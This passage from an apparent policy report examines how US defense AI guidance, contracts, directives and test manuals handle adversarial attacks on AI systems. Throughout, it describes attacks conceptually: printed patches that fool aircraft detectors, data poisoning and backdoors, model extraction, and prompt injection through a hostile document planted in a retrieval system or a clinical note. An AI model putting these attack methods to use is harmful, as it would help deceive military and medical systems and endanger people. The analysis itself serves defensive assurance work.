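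Whether a company had to follow the guidelines depended on its contract. Dunnmon told FedScoop that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) could write the guidance into a project's statement of work and contractual milestones. DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* says that a company might have a contractual duty to comply, which it usually met by getting DIU to accept a completed worksheet. No statute defined compliance. The guidelines applied only to DIU's own purchases, a small fraction of what the military buys.

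Within that fraction, DIU's arrangement was stricter than the Toolkit's, because someone outside the company read the answers and could send them back. A DIU program manager led each project with help from a technical expert and a separate responsible AI team. It is less clear whether anyone could check the program's own judgments, because DIU does not explain in its review whether the responsible AI team could overrule the program manager, who wanted a working prototype.

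The standard for acceptance was also low. DIU wrote that a successful process "does not mean that issues have been resolved", only that the participants have raised and documented them. A vendor could meet that standard by reporting that a patch defeats its detector, without proposing a remedy.

DIU sensibly did this so that vendors would disclose vulnerabilities without fear of legal or contractual trouble, since a company that loses money by admitting a weakness will soon stop looking for weaknesses. But somebody then has to decide whether a weakness is serious enough to delay the system. An accepted worksheet is more useful to that person than a bare "yes", but it doesn't settle whether to delay.

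### What eleven vendors' experience showed

Eleven vendors tried the worksheets during 2022. DIU estimated that each worksheet took 2 to 6 hours per stage, so a project with one at each of the three stages would need 6 to 18 hours. That is enough time to describe a test against adversarial attack, but probably not to design a patch, print it and photograph it from several angles. DIU advised programs to include responsible AI work in the statement of work so that vendors could price it. A program that wants an attack test would have to budget for it in the same way.

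DIU does not discuss adversarial attacks in the review, but several of its observations are relevant to them. One vendor hesitated to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing something about its algorithm. DIU satisfied the vendor by promising confidentiality and asking for a description of its metrics instead of its source code. This compromise would be less useful for assessing robustness against attack. Program A, which ran a weak attack on its detector and scored 90%, could describe its metrics well, but finding the flaw required a separate team with full details of the system.

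The situation after deployment was worse. The department often lacked both the people and the tools to monitor a vendor's performance, so it relied on vendors to monitor themselves. Its customers rarely set aside money for monitoring. Most vendors that reached deployment were also slow or reluctant to share how they ran and updated their models unless the government specifically required it. If an enemy began hiding aircraft from a fielded detector, the company that sold it would be looking for the problem while having the most to lose by reporting it.

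DIU wanted the department to set technical standards for audits and to train staff to carry them out. At the end of 2022, it knew of no audit of the AI in a deployed defense system, even though it had unusually good access to such projects.

DIU also noticed that companies with a solid grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and suggested considering this when choosing among bidders. Eleven vendors are too few to prove much, and a well-run company would probably do well at both. The suggestion could still help with robustness against attack, because a program office can ask each company who has tried to break its model while several are still competing for the contract.

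### Two projects with other problems

DIU's 2021 report included two case studies. In one, a team working on software to examine x-ray images realized that the system could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions, and tested the model on rare classes of image. The worksheets evidently helped the team find and address a dangerous fault, but rare conditions are natural variation, not deliberate attempts to fool the software.

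The other project, "Countering Foreign Malign Influence", had real opponents. *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"*, by the contractor Quantifind, describes the project. Its software used public and commercially available information to map relationships between people and organizations, including international criminals who try to disguise their identities. A target who knows that analysts use such software has a motive to plant false records for it to find. For instance, a criminal network might register shell companies with invented directors so that the map connects the wrong people.

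Quantifind reported two technical lessons. The first is that larger language models can improve performance but introduce bias and irregular results, so the team had to weigh the improvement against those problems. The second is that developers should keep measuring the performance of each model and of the whole system. Neither lesson concerns an opponent deliberately feeding the software false information, though this project had more reason than most to expect one. Measuring the whole system could expose some planted records if the test data contained any.

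Quantifind praised the worksheets for getting known problems "on the table" between the company and the government, and said that DIU's guidelines mirrored many of its existing practices. A company that already follows such practices may learn little from the questions, and it has an interest in saying that it passed.

### A supplier's account of SHIELD

Pryon, which sells AI software for searching an organization's documents, has published an undated guide to how its deployment method follows SHIELD. The guide covers all seven stages and mentions adversarial attack in one sentence, under testing. Pryon says that before that stage begins, its development team "will already have tested" the product "to mitigate the risk of any adversarial attacks or model drift".

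The testers are therefore the people who built the product. Pryon doesn't name an attack, give a score or describe what the testers knew and could change. Testing also doesn't mitigate a risk unless somebody fixes the weaknesses it reveals. Pryon's sentence joins attack to drift with "or", much as CDAO does in item 5.1, so a routine check for drift would be enough to make part of it true.

"Will already have tested" also describes Pryon's usual procedure for every future customer, so it can't be a report on the system that any one of them receives. That matters for this sort of product, known as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Each customer has a different collection, and an attacker who slips one hostile document into it may be able to change the answers, as in the example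 of the hidden line in a news report. A test on Pryon's own documents before delivery would be weak evidence of how the system will handle a customer's collection, which may take in new files every day.

Pryon's customers agree with the company on criteria for success and failure, raise concerns, and take part in tests of performance and security. After deployment, Pryon and the customer hold quarterly reviews to decide which content to update or remove. A customer who understood prompt injection could demand an attack test at any of these points and see the results. But the customer is the office that chose the product and wants it running. Pryon mentions no tester independent of both sides, and no certificate or published result that a third party could examine.

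None of this shows that the product is insecure. Companies seldom put detailed test results in marketing material, and a public list of successful attacks would help attackers. Pryon may well give its customers much better evidence in private. But the guide is an attestation, and readers learn from it only that Pryon says it tests for attack. Pryon could have made a stronger statement in almost as few words by naming an outside team, giving the test date, and saying how many hostile documents the team planted and how many of them worked.

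The guide also shows how a voluntary questionnaire can gain authority as organizations pass it along. Pryon tells government readers that the Toolkit helps agencies judge whether a project is "suitable for deployment", and offers a two-page summary of how the company "adheres to RAI SHIELD". A busy official could mistake this for a certification, but CDAO does not certify products through SHIELD.

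### Two hundred medical testers

CDAO has also organized testing by people who didn't build the systems. On January 2, 2025, it announced the results of a Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program pilot that examined large language model chatbots for use in military medicine. Humane Intelligence, which specializes in evaluating algorithms, ran the pilot with the Defense Health Agency, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

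More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models on two tasks, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, according to DistilINFO's *Essential DoD GenAI Testing Breakthrough Revealed*. The comparison produced more than 800 findings, which MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities* called vulnerabilities. DefenseScoop (2025) emphasized biases that could affect the military healthcare system.

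The 800 findings come to about four per participant. It's hard to judge how safe the models were from that total alone, because the failure rate depends on how many prompts the testers sent. If they had sent 8,000, one prompt in ten would have caused a problem. With 80,000, it would have been one in a hundred. The total also combines three models and two tasks, so a hospital choosing among the models would need the figures for each. It would also need to know how serious the findings were, since a clumsy sentence and a missing drug allergy could each count as one.

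Clinicians were a good choice for finding medical errors. A doctor will notice when a summary omits an allergy, or when the advice changes with the patient's race for no medical reason. A specialist in attacks would test, for example, whether a sentence hidden in a clinical note could make the model leave out a diagnosis. Some of the 200 may have tried this, but "red-teaming" covers both kinds of work, so the total of 800 findings does not show how many came from simulated attacks. A hospital system exposed to real attackers would need both groups, preferably working together, because the attack specialists may not know which omissions would harm a patient.

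The pilot still had people other than the developers use the models, look for faults and record what they found, which SHIELD does not ensure. A claim based on their results therefore rests on more than the developer's word. But the testing's independence was limited, because CDAO sponsored it while also trying to get generative AI into use quickly. CDAO had launched its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell for that purpose in mid-December, after closing Task Force Lima. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the pilot complemented the cell's work.

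The two aims can be compatible, since faults are cheaper to fix when testers catch them early, but they conflict when testers find a problem that should stop a popular project. An office that wants AI in use quickly will be tempted to treat 800 findings as a list of improvements to make, even though some may be good reasons to wait.

Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that CDAO planned to turn the results into repeatable test datasets for evaluating later models and tools. A hospital could then put the same questions to several vendors' products and compare the answers. For testing resistance to adversarial attack, a fixed dataset has the same weakness as a scanner's standard prompts, but CDAO could keep some questions secret and pay skilled people to add more. Even then, the dataset alone would not oblige anyone to use it or to reject a model that does badly.

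*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, urged CDAO to take firmer steps by going beyond vendor-led pilots, standardizing AI safety thresholds for purchases, and making red-teaming possible before deployment. Under a common threshold, a figure like 800 would have a consequence, because a model would either pass or fail. The threshold would also need to vary with the use, for the same reasons the Pathway avoids uniform rules.

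### Practice bids and planned features

Contractors who wanted to work with CDAO tried the Toolkit in a training session on November 30, 2023, about two weeks after its public release. The slides by Robinson and Hanna (2023), in *Responsible AI*, contain four invented bids for systems that would screen job candidates, recognize hostile forces in war zones, identify risk factors for health insurers, and answer questions about veterans' benefits.

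Each group had 15 minutes to discuss social, political, economic or sustainability issues. Groups were to discuss technical and operational issues "as time permits", although an adversarial attack would most naturally fall under those two headings of CDAO's risk guide. The organizers then sent everyone to section 4 of SHIELD, on development and acquisition, which had no question about attack. A group bidding to recognize hostile forces could therefore have finished the exercise without considering that those forces might try to avoid recognition.

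The demonstration was too short to judge the Toolkit by, but its choice of topics suggests what the organizers thought newcomers most needed to hear. Robinson and Hanna also planned to ask the contractors, "What would prevent you from using a site like this?" The slides include only the question, not the answers, which would have been some of the best evidence available on why companies do or don't use the Toolkit.

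CDAO's talks describe features and plans. In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna listed a version of the Toolkit that the team had developed for NATO. They planned to try the Toolkit on other projects across the department and collect the lessons, build versions for classified networks, and track how responsible AI affects mission success. Tracking that effect would have required CDAO to know which programs had used the Toolkit and how their systems had performed.

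Six months later, Brooks still described the web application as a minimum viable product and planned to run more pilots. Brooks also hoped to connect the Toolkit to testing and cybersecurity software, which could much improve the evidence about robustness against attack. If a testing tool sent its results straight into the assessment, a reader would see which attack the team had run and how the model scored, and would depend less on the team's description.

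By September 2025, Johnson was presenting crowdsourcing as one answer to the shortage of assurance staff, rapid technical change and immature testing methods. The other two were automation and bringing in people from several disciplines. The slides also list features that map the Toolkit to other standards, including MIL-STD-882E, the military's safety standard. A team that already has to follow one of these standards could reuse its answers, which might persuade more teams to take part.

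### What remains unpublished

In the three talks, CDAO's speakers did not say how many programs had opened the Toolkit, finished an assessment or skipped the items on attack. They named no program that had stopped at a gate, and none that had changed its design because of a question about attack. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* lets organizations ask themselves whether they are "effectively leveraging" the Toolkit, but it doesn't produce a public total of their answers.

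GAO's 2023 and the Inspector General's 2024 audit criticisms of CDAO's guidance both concern documents that the department had not yet finished. They don't establish how well programs used the worksheets they already had.

The closest thing to a public example of a project stopping comes from DIU. It wrote in its 2021 guidelines that some proposed systems "may have no route to responsible deployment", and that dropping them was an acceptable outcome. Dunnmon told Federal News Network that some people had looked at the work needed to maintain an AI system and doubted it was worthwhile, and that DIU had replied that they might be right. Dunnmon gave no names or numbers, and these people were worried about the work of upkeep, not about enemy attack.

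There are good reasons to keep completed worksheets private, since DIU had promised its vendors confidentiality and an enemy could exploit the answers. But CDAO could publish totals, such as the number of programs that had brought in outside attackers, without breaching confidentiality or exposing any particular system. It may not know that number, because programs didn't have to submit their answers.

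## Directive 3000.09 and operational testing of weapons

Some weapons programs must submit their work to people outside the program. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, took effect on January 25, 2023, seven months after the Pathway came out. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved both. The directive replaced a policy that an earlier deputy secretary, Ashton Carter, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It binds the military services and defense agencies, and the word "will" in its text marks a requirement.

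### Which systems it covers

An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* one attacks only targets an operator has selected. The semi-autonomous group is large because it includes weapons whose software finds and points out possible targets, as long as the operator still chooses which to attack.

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines or any AI that isn't part of a weapon system. Whether it applies to an aircraft detector therefore depends on what the detector is attached to. The last column below covers a separate manual on testing AI and assumes that the department acquired each system through its regular process.

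| System | Directive's design and testing duties | Senior review | AI test manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks parked aircraft by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that points out aircraft for an operator to choose from | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while an operator supervises | Yes | No | Yes |
| Detector that analysts run on aerial images | No | No | Yes |
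| Chatbot that summarizes foreign news | No | No | No |

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to the analysts' detector, even if it feeds a list of targets. In that case, a printed patch that fools the detector could spoil a strike just as surely as one that fools a drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would probably bring the detector under the directive.

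### Duties on every covered weapon

The services and agencies must "design the system to utilize robust AI, in accordance with" the Pathway, so that it is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". This requirement covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It is much firmer than anything in the Toolkit, and because it mentions attack separately, a program can't meet it by testing only for natural conditions such as fog and glare.

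Weapons also "will go through" rigorous verification and realistic testing, both during development and in operational conditions, to provide enough confidence that they work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Program B tested against an adaptive adversary, but Program A did not, because it attacked its detector with standard patches that weren't designed to counter the blurring filter. Limiting the countermeasures to "realistic and practicable" ones is sensible, since a patch that can't be printed poses little threat to an airfield.

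The testing section is weaker. Testers must confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements", so the result depends on what those requirements cover. If they specify performance in rain and at night but omit adversarial patches, a weapon could pass this part of the test and still be easy to fool. The directive orders CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering to work on "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles and the Pathway, but CDAO's public list includes none, as with the Pathway's line 4.2.

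The directive also defines minimizing failure too narrowly. It lists spoofing, decoys and supply chain infiltration among the causes of failure, but it defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or things that commanders did not intend to target. A patch that makes a drone mistake an airliner for a bomber could cause one. A patch that hides a bomber makes the drone hold its fire, so the mission fails without an unintended engagement. The duty to work against adaptive adversaries covers both patches, so a program should not measure failure by unintended engagements alone.

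The directive also requires "appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. Anti-tamper features make captured equipment harder to take apart and copy. They are useful for AI because an enemy who recovers the model from a crashed drone can take their time testing adversarial patches on it, but they don't stop a patch from working once it is used.

Finally, testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". A program needs this ability when an enemy starts using a new kind of adversarial patch. Rapid retraining also creates another way for poisoned data to enter the model, because a unit in a hurry has little time to check the new images.

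### Who can say no

Unless exempt, autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. None of these officials answers to the program manager. If they refuse, the directive's flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system."

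The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of autonomous ones. The exempt autonomous weapons include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. All exempt weapons must still meet the design and testing requirements, but no senior panel checks that they do.

Before development, the reviewers verify that there are plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". Before fielding, they verify that testing has assessed its performance under such conditions. The directive ties the standard to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outsiders interfering with the weapon, rather than setting a fixed score. This is reasonable, since a system that jams radios needs less certainty than one that drops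 bombs, but it requires the reviewers to judge whether an attack test is good. A working group with members from CDAO and the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation helps them.

The deputy secretary may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only the review and its checks, so the duties to build robust AI and test it remain. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records a provision on notifying Congress of these waivers.

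The review's effectiveness is hard to judge. In 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it under the 2012 policy, according to a congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). At a briefing in January 2023, a department official would not tell civil society groups whether any had done so since. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 version's flow chart and working group turned a vague process into a usable one without adding major new limits. As of June 2026, the department still disclosed little about which weapons it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a reviewer has ever rejected a weapon because it was too easy to fool.

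### How the Pathway gains force

The directive gives the Pathway authority over weapons programs that it lacks on its own. It states that AI in covered weapons "will be consistent with" the ethical principles and the Pathway. For weapons that need senior review, the reviewers must verify before development that "plans are in place to ensure consistency" with both, and before fielding that the AI's deployment and use will be consistent with them.

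Consistency with the Pathway is not very demanding, because the Pathway leaves attack testing up to programs. The Pathway's definition of robust AI is more useful, since the directive takes it from the glossary and makes it a design requirement. That requirement applies equally to weapons exempt from senior review, such as a drone that points out aircraft to an operator, but no senior reviewer asks about it.

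CDAO, which wrote the Toolkit, said that the otherwise voluntary Toolkit "could be used for this purpose", meaning to show that a project has plans for consistency. The three reviewers have not committed to accepting a completed SHIELD assessment as sufficient. CDAO has a seat on their working group but no vote on the weapon.

Consistency with the principles and the Pathway is only one of seven things reviewers must verify before development, and again before fielding. The others include human judgment over the use of force, risks to people and things that aren't targets, cybersecurity, testing and a legal review. A SHIELD file could help with several of these. A good Statement of Concern about patches, with test results attached, would give a reviewer what they need to judge the testing, while a bare "yes" to item 5.1 would show neither a plan nor a result. CDAO called the package it was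 developing for these reviews "supporting documentation", and a SHIELD file could likewise support a submission but not replace it.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. CSIS noted that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on September 3, but it is unconfirmed whether the department has issued a new version, so anyone planning a program should check before relying on the 2023 text.

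A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. In the letter, which DefenseScoop obtained, he described the existing directive as ensuring that weapons are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation". He warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after a friendly-fire or civilian harm incident, and that an enemy that knew this would have a reason to cause one deliberately by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

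An attack that makes the weapon hit the wrong target is a more serious threat than a hidden bomber, because it only has to work once, in front of cameras.

There is also a good case for revising the directive often, since a yearly review could keep up with new attacks and cover targeting software that the current definitions miss. But a new version could drop the few sentences that give the Pathway its authority over weapons, even if the Pathway itself stayed the same. Losing the directive's own language on adversarial attacks and adaptive adversaries would matter more.

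### What the test manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on December 9, 2024. It sets out how to carry out operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including ones that aren't weapons. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how well it destroys its targets. The wording on attacks against AI gets weaker or stronger depending on the part of the manual:

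| Where attack comes up | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Live fire testing | Must include | Counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction |
| Operational and live fire test plans | Must account for | Conditions that push the system outside its expected limits, with malicious data poisoning as an example |
| Methods for testing AI models | Will involve | Scientific test methods, with robustness against adversarial inputs as an example of what to measure |
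| Tracking a model's performance | May include | Performance "in the presence of adversarial attacks" |

For a system that goes through live fire testing, this is the clearest requirement on attack in any of these documents. Even if testers are short of time, they cannot leave out evasion. But a detector that analysts use at their desks may never have a live fire test, because it doesn't come under fire or destroy anything. For such a detector, the documents mention attack only as an example or an option, so a test plan could cover poisoning and omit adversarial patches.

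A smaller problem is the glossary's definition of extraction as retrieving information or features from data "using AI techniques". That describes ordinary data analysis, so a tester who followed it literally could mark extraction as tested without trying to steal the model. The glossary defines evasion and data poisoning well enough.

The manual also sets no minimum score and doesn't specify how skilled or well informed the attackers should be. The overall test strategy must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, but these measure performance under attack only if testers choose to calculate them from tests that include attacks. Any additional metrics depend on the program's needs.

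The manual is much better on access and independence. The program manager must ensure that operational and live fire testers can get the training data, the model's technical specifications, and the trained models. Testers can then attempt a white-box attack, like Program B's outside team. They must also hold back an independent test set that the developers never see, which stops a vendor from tuning its model to the test data. A hidden test set doesn't simulate an enemy who studies the model and designs a new patch, so the testers still have to build their own attacks.

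The manual also requires testers to consider how well a system meets the five ethical principles, and the test strategy must "document and demonstrate" alignment with them. For both requirements, the manual refers readers to the Toolkit "for specifics", and it states that testing "will be integrated into" the Toolkit's responsible AI life cycle. The Toolkit is voluntary, but it supplies the detail for a mandatory evaluation. A test agency could therefore reasonably ask a program for its SHIELD answers, though the manual doesn't require anyone to complete that assessment.

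The AI manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, so it suits an aircraft detector. Its biggest gap is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. Prompt injection is therefore outside its scope. A large language model bought through the acquisition system may still face ordinary operational testing under the parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), but without the AI manual's rules on attack.

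### Who approves the test plans

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews and approves operational and live fire test plans for the department's most expensive programs, called major defense acquisition programs, and for any others the office places under its oversight. Exceptions to the AI manual for systems on the oversight list also require the director's approval. Under Directive 3000.09, the office evaluates whether the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it oversees have met testing standards that account for "potential adversary action".

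Smaller programs don't need the director's approval under the directive. The manual still applies to them, and an operational test agency separate from the program office must plan and run the tests, so the results are more than self-attestation. But nobody at headquarters has to check whether the agency chose an easy attack.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The directive and the manual had given the office standards to write, plans to approve and exceptions to judge, in addition to its work on ships, aircraft and other systems. A smaller staff has to oversee fewer programs or read each plan less closely. AI plans need close reading because the flaw in an attack like Program A's is a technical detail that a quick reader would miss.

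### Tying a claim to a test

These rules require testing but do not specify how a program should connect the results to its claim of robustness. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. The team comes from CDAO, the nonprofit MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

Developers begin with an *assurance claim*, a statement that the people affected by a system need to have enough confidence in. The top claim is always that the system, when operating within its defined scope, will do what it is meant to without introducing unacceptable risks. Developers break this into smaller claims and decide in advance what evidence each one needs and how it will be reviewed. The argument and evidence together form the assurance case. The developers then test the system, fix the problems they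 find, retest it, and submit the case for review and acceptance. After the system is fielded, they must reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

Programs A and B show why it helps to agree in advance on what counts as evidence. Suppose both had started with the claim that an enemy who knows the whole system, including the filter, cannot use a printed patch to push accuracy below 70%, and they had agreed that only an attack designed around the filter would count as evidence. Program A's score of 90% would then be irrelevant, and Program B's 31% would disprove the claim. B would have to improve the detector and test it again, or narrow the claim, perhaps to airfields where a second sensor checks the first. Otherwise, someone would have to knowingly accept the risk.

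Kapusta and colleagues also want a single assurance case because separate reviews can each miss the same attack. In their example, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither considers that an adversarial patch might make the robot move dangerously, so both approve it. If the developers had thought to list the patch as a risk, an assurance case would require evidence about it before anyone could accept the top claim.

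That is a large condition, because the framework sets no required level of performance or risk, prescribes no test methods, and assigns no roles. The developers write the claims and set up the protocols for reviewing them. A program could claim only that its detector resists one standard attack, have a colleague review the result, and produce a well-organized assurance case for a detector that is easy to fool. The paper acknowledges that the process needs more detail before programs can use it in practice, and because it is a conference-style paper, no one is obliged to try.

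For an autonomous weapon, though, most of what the framework lacks is available elsewhere. An operational test agency could run the attack with full access to the model, and the three senior reviewers could insist on a specific claim about patches before approving the weapon for fielding. The 2023 directive neither prohibits nor requires the reviewers' asking for such a claim.

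## Cybersecurity authorization and the 2025 AI tailoring guide

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to the analysts' aircraft detector because it isn't part of a weapon, but the detector still needs an authority to operate before it can run on the department's networks. Every department system needs one, and an official can refuse to grant it. A program that doesn't use the Toolkit therefore still has to convince an official that its system is secure.

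### How a system gets approved

The department's process is based on NIST's Risk Management Framework. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report on securing AI systems (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), lists the framework's seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor.

To categorize a system, its owners rate the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the detector, they would probably rate integrity high, because a false count could leave enemy bombers unnoticed. The ratings determine a baseline set of controls, which are security measures such as restricting who can log in or recording every change to the software. The program can adjust the baseline but must explain any departures in its security plan.

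After the program puts the controls in place, an assessor checks them and writes a report. The program fixes the problems it can and lists the rest in a plan of action with milestones. The whole package then goes to the authorizing official, who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A refusal keeps the system out of operation, since department organizations may run only systems with a current approval. The official can also authorize a system with conditions, for example when a program has skipped steps or lacks evidence. If the program can't fix a serious flaw before deployment, the official can approve the system anyway, but must justify the decision and record the risks, and a named person must accept responsibility for the flaw.

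Under NIST's general framework, the authorizing official decides how independent the assessor must be, and the assessor can come from the same organization if they don't assess their own work. The official belongs to the component that wants the system, so there may be pressure to approve it. But the official is outside the program office, has to review the evidence and can reject it, so an approval isn't self-attestation. This is a much stronger check than SHIELD, where the engineer who ran a test may also approve the result.

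### Approving the server but not the model

The Toolkit relies on the cybersecurity authorization process for SHIELD's questions about security approvals, including item 5.2. A team can answer them by citing its authorization, so the value of those answers depends on what the authorization covers.

The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), written by the chief information officer's staff, divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer is the hosting environment, including the computers, storage and network. It needs an authority to operate (ATO), but "AI models do not need an ATO". Instead, a model goes through a lighter process called Assess Only. The program adds the resulting evidence, such as test results and purchasing documents, to the host system's package.

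Adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization. The cybersecurity team must check that the model won't create unacceptable risk, and the authorizing official makes the final decision on whether to reopen the approval. A detector could therefore run under an approval granted before the detector existed. This makes sense because if every retrained model needed a full authorization, units would retrain less often, and a detector would stay vulnerable to a new adversarial patch for longer.

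But security checks can easily miss the patch. Scanners look for known software flaws, whereas a detector's weakness to a patch comes from how it learned to recognize aircraft. The server may have no known flaws, allow only authorized staff to log in, and receive encrypted images from the camera, but an enemy can still put a patch on an aircraft before the camera takes the picture.

Responsibility for finding this weakness is also unclear. DoD leaves performance expectations to the Toolkit and to each component's own use cases. It says authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance measures should inform their decisions. The Toolkit relies on the authorization process for security approvals. A patch attack is a security problem that shows up as poor performance, so authorizing officials and Toolkit users could each reasonably assume that the other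 has dealt with it. Program A could have a properly authorized server and a truthful "yes" in SHIELD while its detector remained easy to fool.

Securing the host is still worthwhile against the cyber intrusions that the National Academies committee considered most likely. However, approval of the server is not evidence of how well the model resists attack.

### What the guide covers at each stage

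The chief information officer's staff issued the first version of the guide in July 2024 and the second on July 14, 2025. The second version mainly added controls for assessing models. The guide is for cybersecurity staff, system owners and authorizing officials, and DoD tells them to use it alongside the Toolkit. The guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but organizations should use it in their annual reviews of controls.

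For most stages, the guide has one table of threats and another of suggested controls:

| Stage | Attacks listed | Examples of suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | Compromised data, hardware, software or models from suppliers | Records of origin, supplier reviews, tamper detection |
| Development | Poisoning, unauthorized access, theft of training data to build a substitute model | Access limits, threat modeling, penetration testing |
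| Deployment and use | Evasion, model extraction, injection and others, 23 entries in all | Input checks, output filtering, system monitoring |
| Monitoring | Evasion, floods of junk data, queries meant to run up costs | Continuous monitoring, vulnerability scans |
| Retirement | No table | Destruction of data, model weights and test results |

The last row matters because an enemy who recovered a retired detector's weights could use them to design adversarial patches against its successor.

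The entry on poisoning is fairly good. It describes an attacker adding data, changing labels or altering the learning process, and it warns that a backdoor may be hard to detect. The suggested defense is to secure the training environment and monitor training to ensure that the model learns from the correct data. This would help against an intruder but do little if the images were already poisoned when the program obtained them, so the design-stage controls on suppliers and data origins have to cover that case.

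The entry on evasion is much weaker. DoD gives one general remedy for all 23 deployment threats: configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Most of these limit who can reach the system and what they can change, so they don't address a printed patch. The remedy doesn't include training the model on patched images, adding a second sensor or testing the model by attacking it. DoD covers evasion again in the monitoring stage, where it advises strong monitoring and a defense against attempts to mislead it.

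The guide has no separate entry for adversarial testing. The closest is penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. The guide lists it only in the development table, for both the infrastructure and the model. Penetration testing of a model could mean attacking it with adversarial patches, but the guide doesn't define the term, and a tester trained on networks might just try to steal the model's files. The same table lists threat modeling for AI models, which one web version of SHIELD's item 5.2 leaves out. Together, the two controls could produce a good test if the team recognized the patch as a threat and then asked the testers to try one.

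### Which parts are mandatory

The guide uses "must" often but describes its contents as "tailoring guidance and best practices". Stakeholders choose which of the listed controls to apply, based on what is "appropriate and feasible". A program can therefore decide against penetration testing its model without breaking a rule in the guide.

The system must still be assessed and authorized, and duties from other policies still apply. A 2023 department memorandum requires organizations to select and implement controls from the baselines for national security systems. A control in a system's baseline therefore applies whatever the guide advises, unless the program documents a departure from that control. DoD also warns that tailoring doesn't let programs skip steps or accept unmanageable risks.

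Some of the guide's testing instructions are firmer than its tables. After a team has strengthened a model's security, it "must perform rigorous data focused T&E" to ensure the model performs within accepted limits. The guide cites the department's testing instruction and the Toolkit for this requirement, which doesn't mention performance under attack. In its discussion of suppliers, the guide says that testing in a realistic contested environment "is needed" to confirm that defenses work. Teams should then add the model's test results to the authorization package.

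The most useful advice may be for data scientists to agree with the authorizing official on what must be shown at each "control gate" before a model moves to the next stage. Unlike the gates in SHIELD, these involve an official who can refuse permission to operate, and who could require an attack like Program B's before the model moves on.

But the official has to think of asking for a patch test, and one who has spent a career securing networks may not know that the test exists. The 2025 AI tailoring guide acknowledges that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to what evidence is sufficient, and it lets each organization set its own tolerance for risk within the department's policies. One official could therefore require a patch test while another approves the same detector based on a software scan.

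### Tracing evasion to a control

MITRE's report matches individual attacks with individual controls, which the guide's tables don't do. Kressel and colleagues wrote it partly because NIST had not yet adapted its catalog of controls to AI. They warn that assessors who rely on criteria for traditional systems may miss threats specific to AI. The report gives MITRE's views rather than government policy. Kressel and colleagues start with ATLAS, MITRE's public catalog of attacks on AI, which is also the source of the threats in the department's guide. They then assign controls to four parts of a system: the environment, the AI platform, the model and the data.

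For evasion, they list three controls, all under the platform and none under the model. A separate entry on physical breaches specifically mentions using a patch to deceive a classifier, and assigns a fourth control, SR-9, to the environment. None of the four is a natural fit for a patch on an enemy aircraft:

| Control | What it covers | Use against a printed patch |
|---|---|---|
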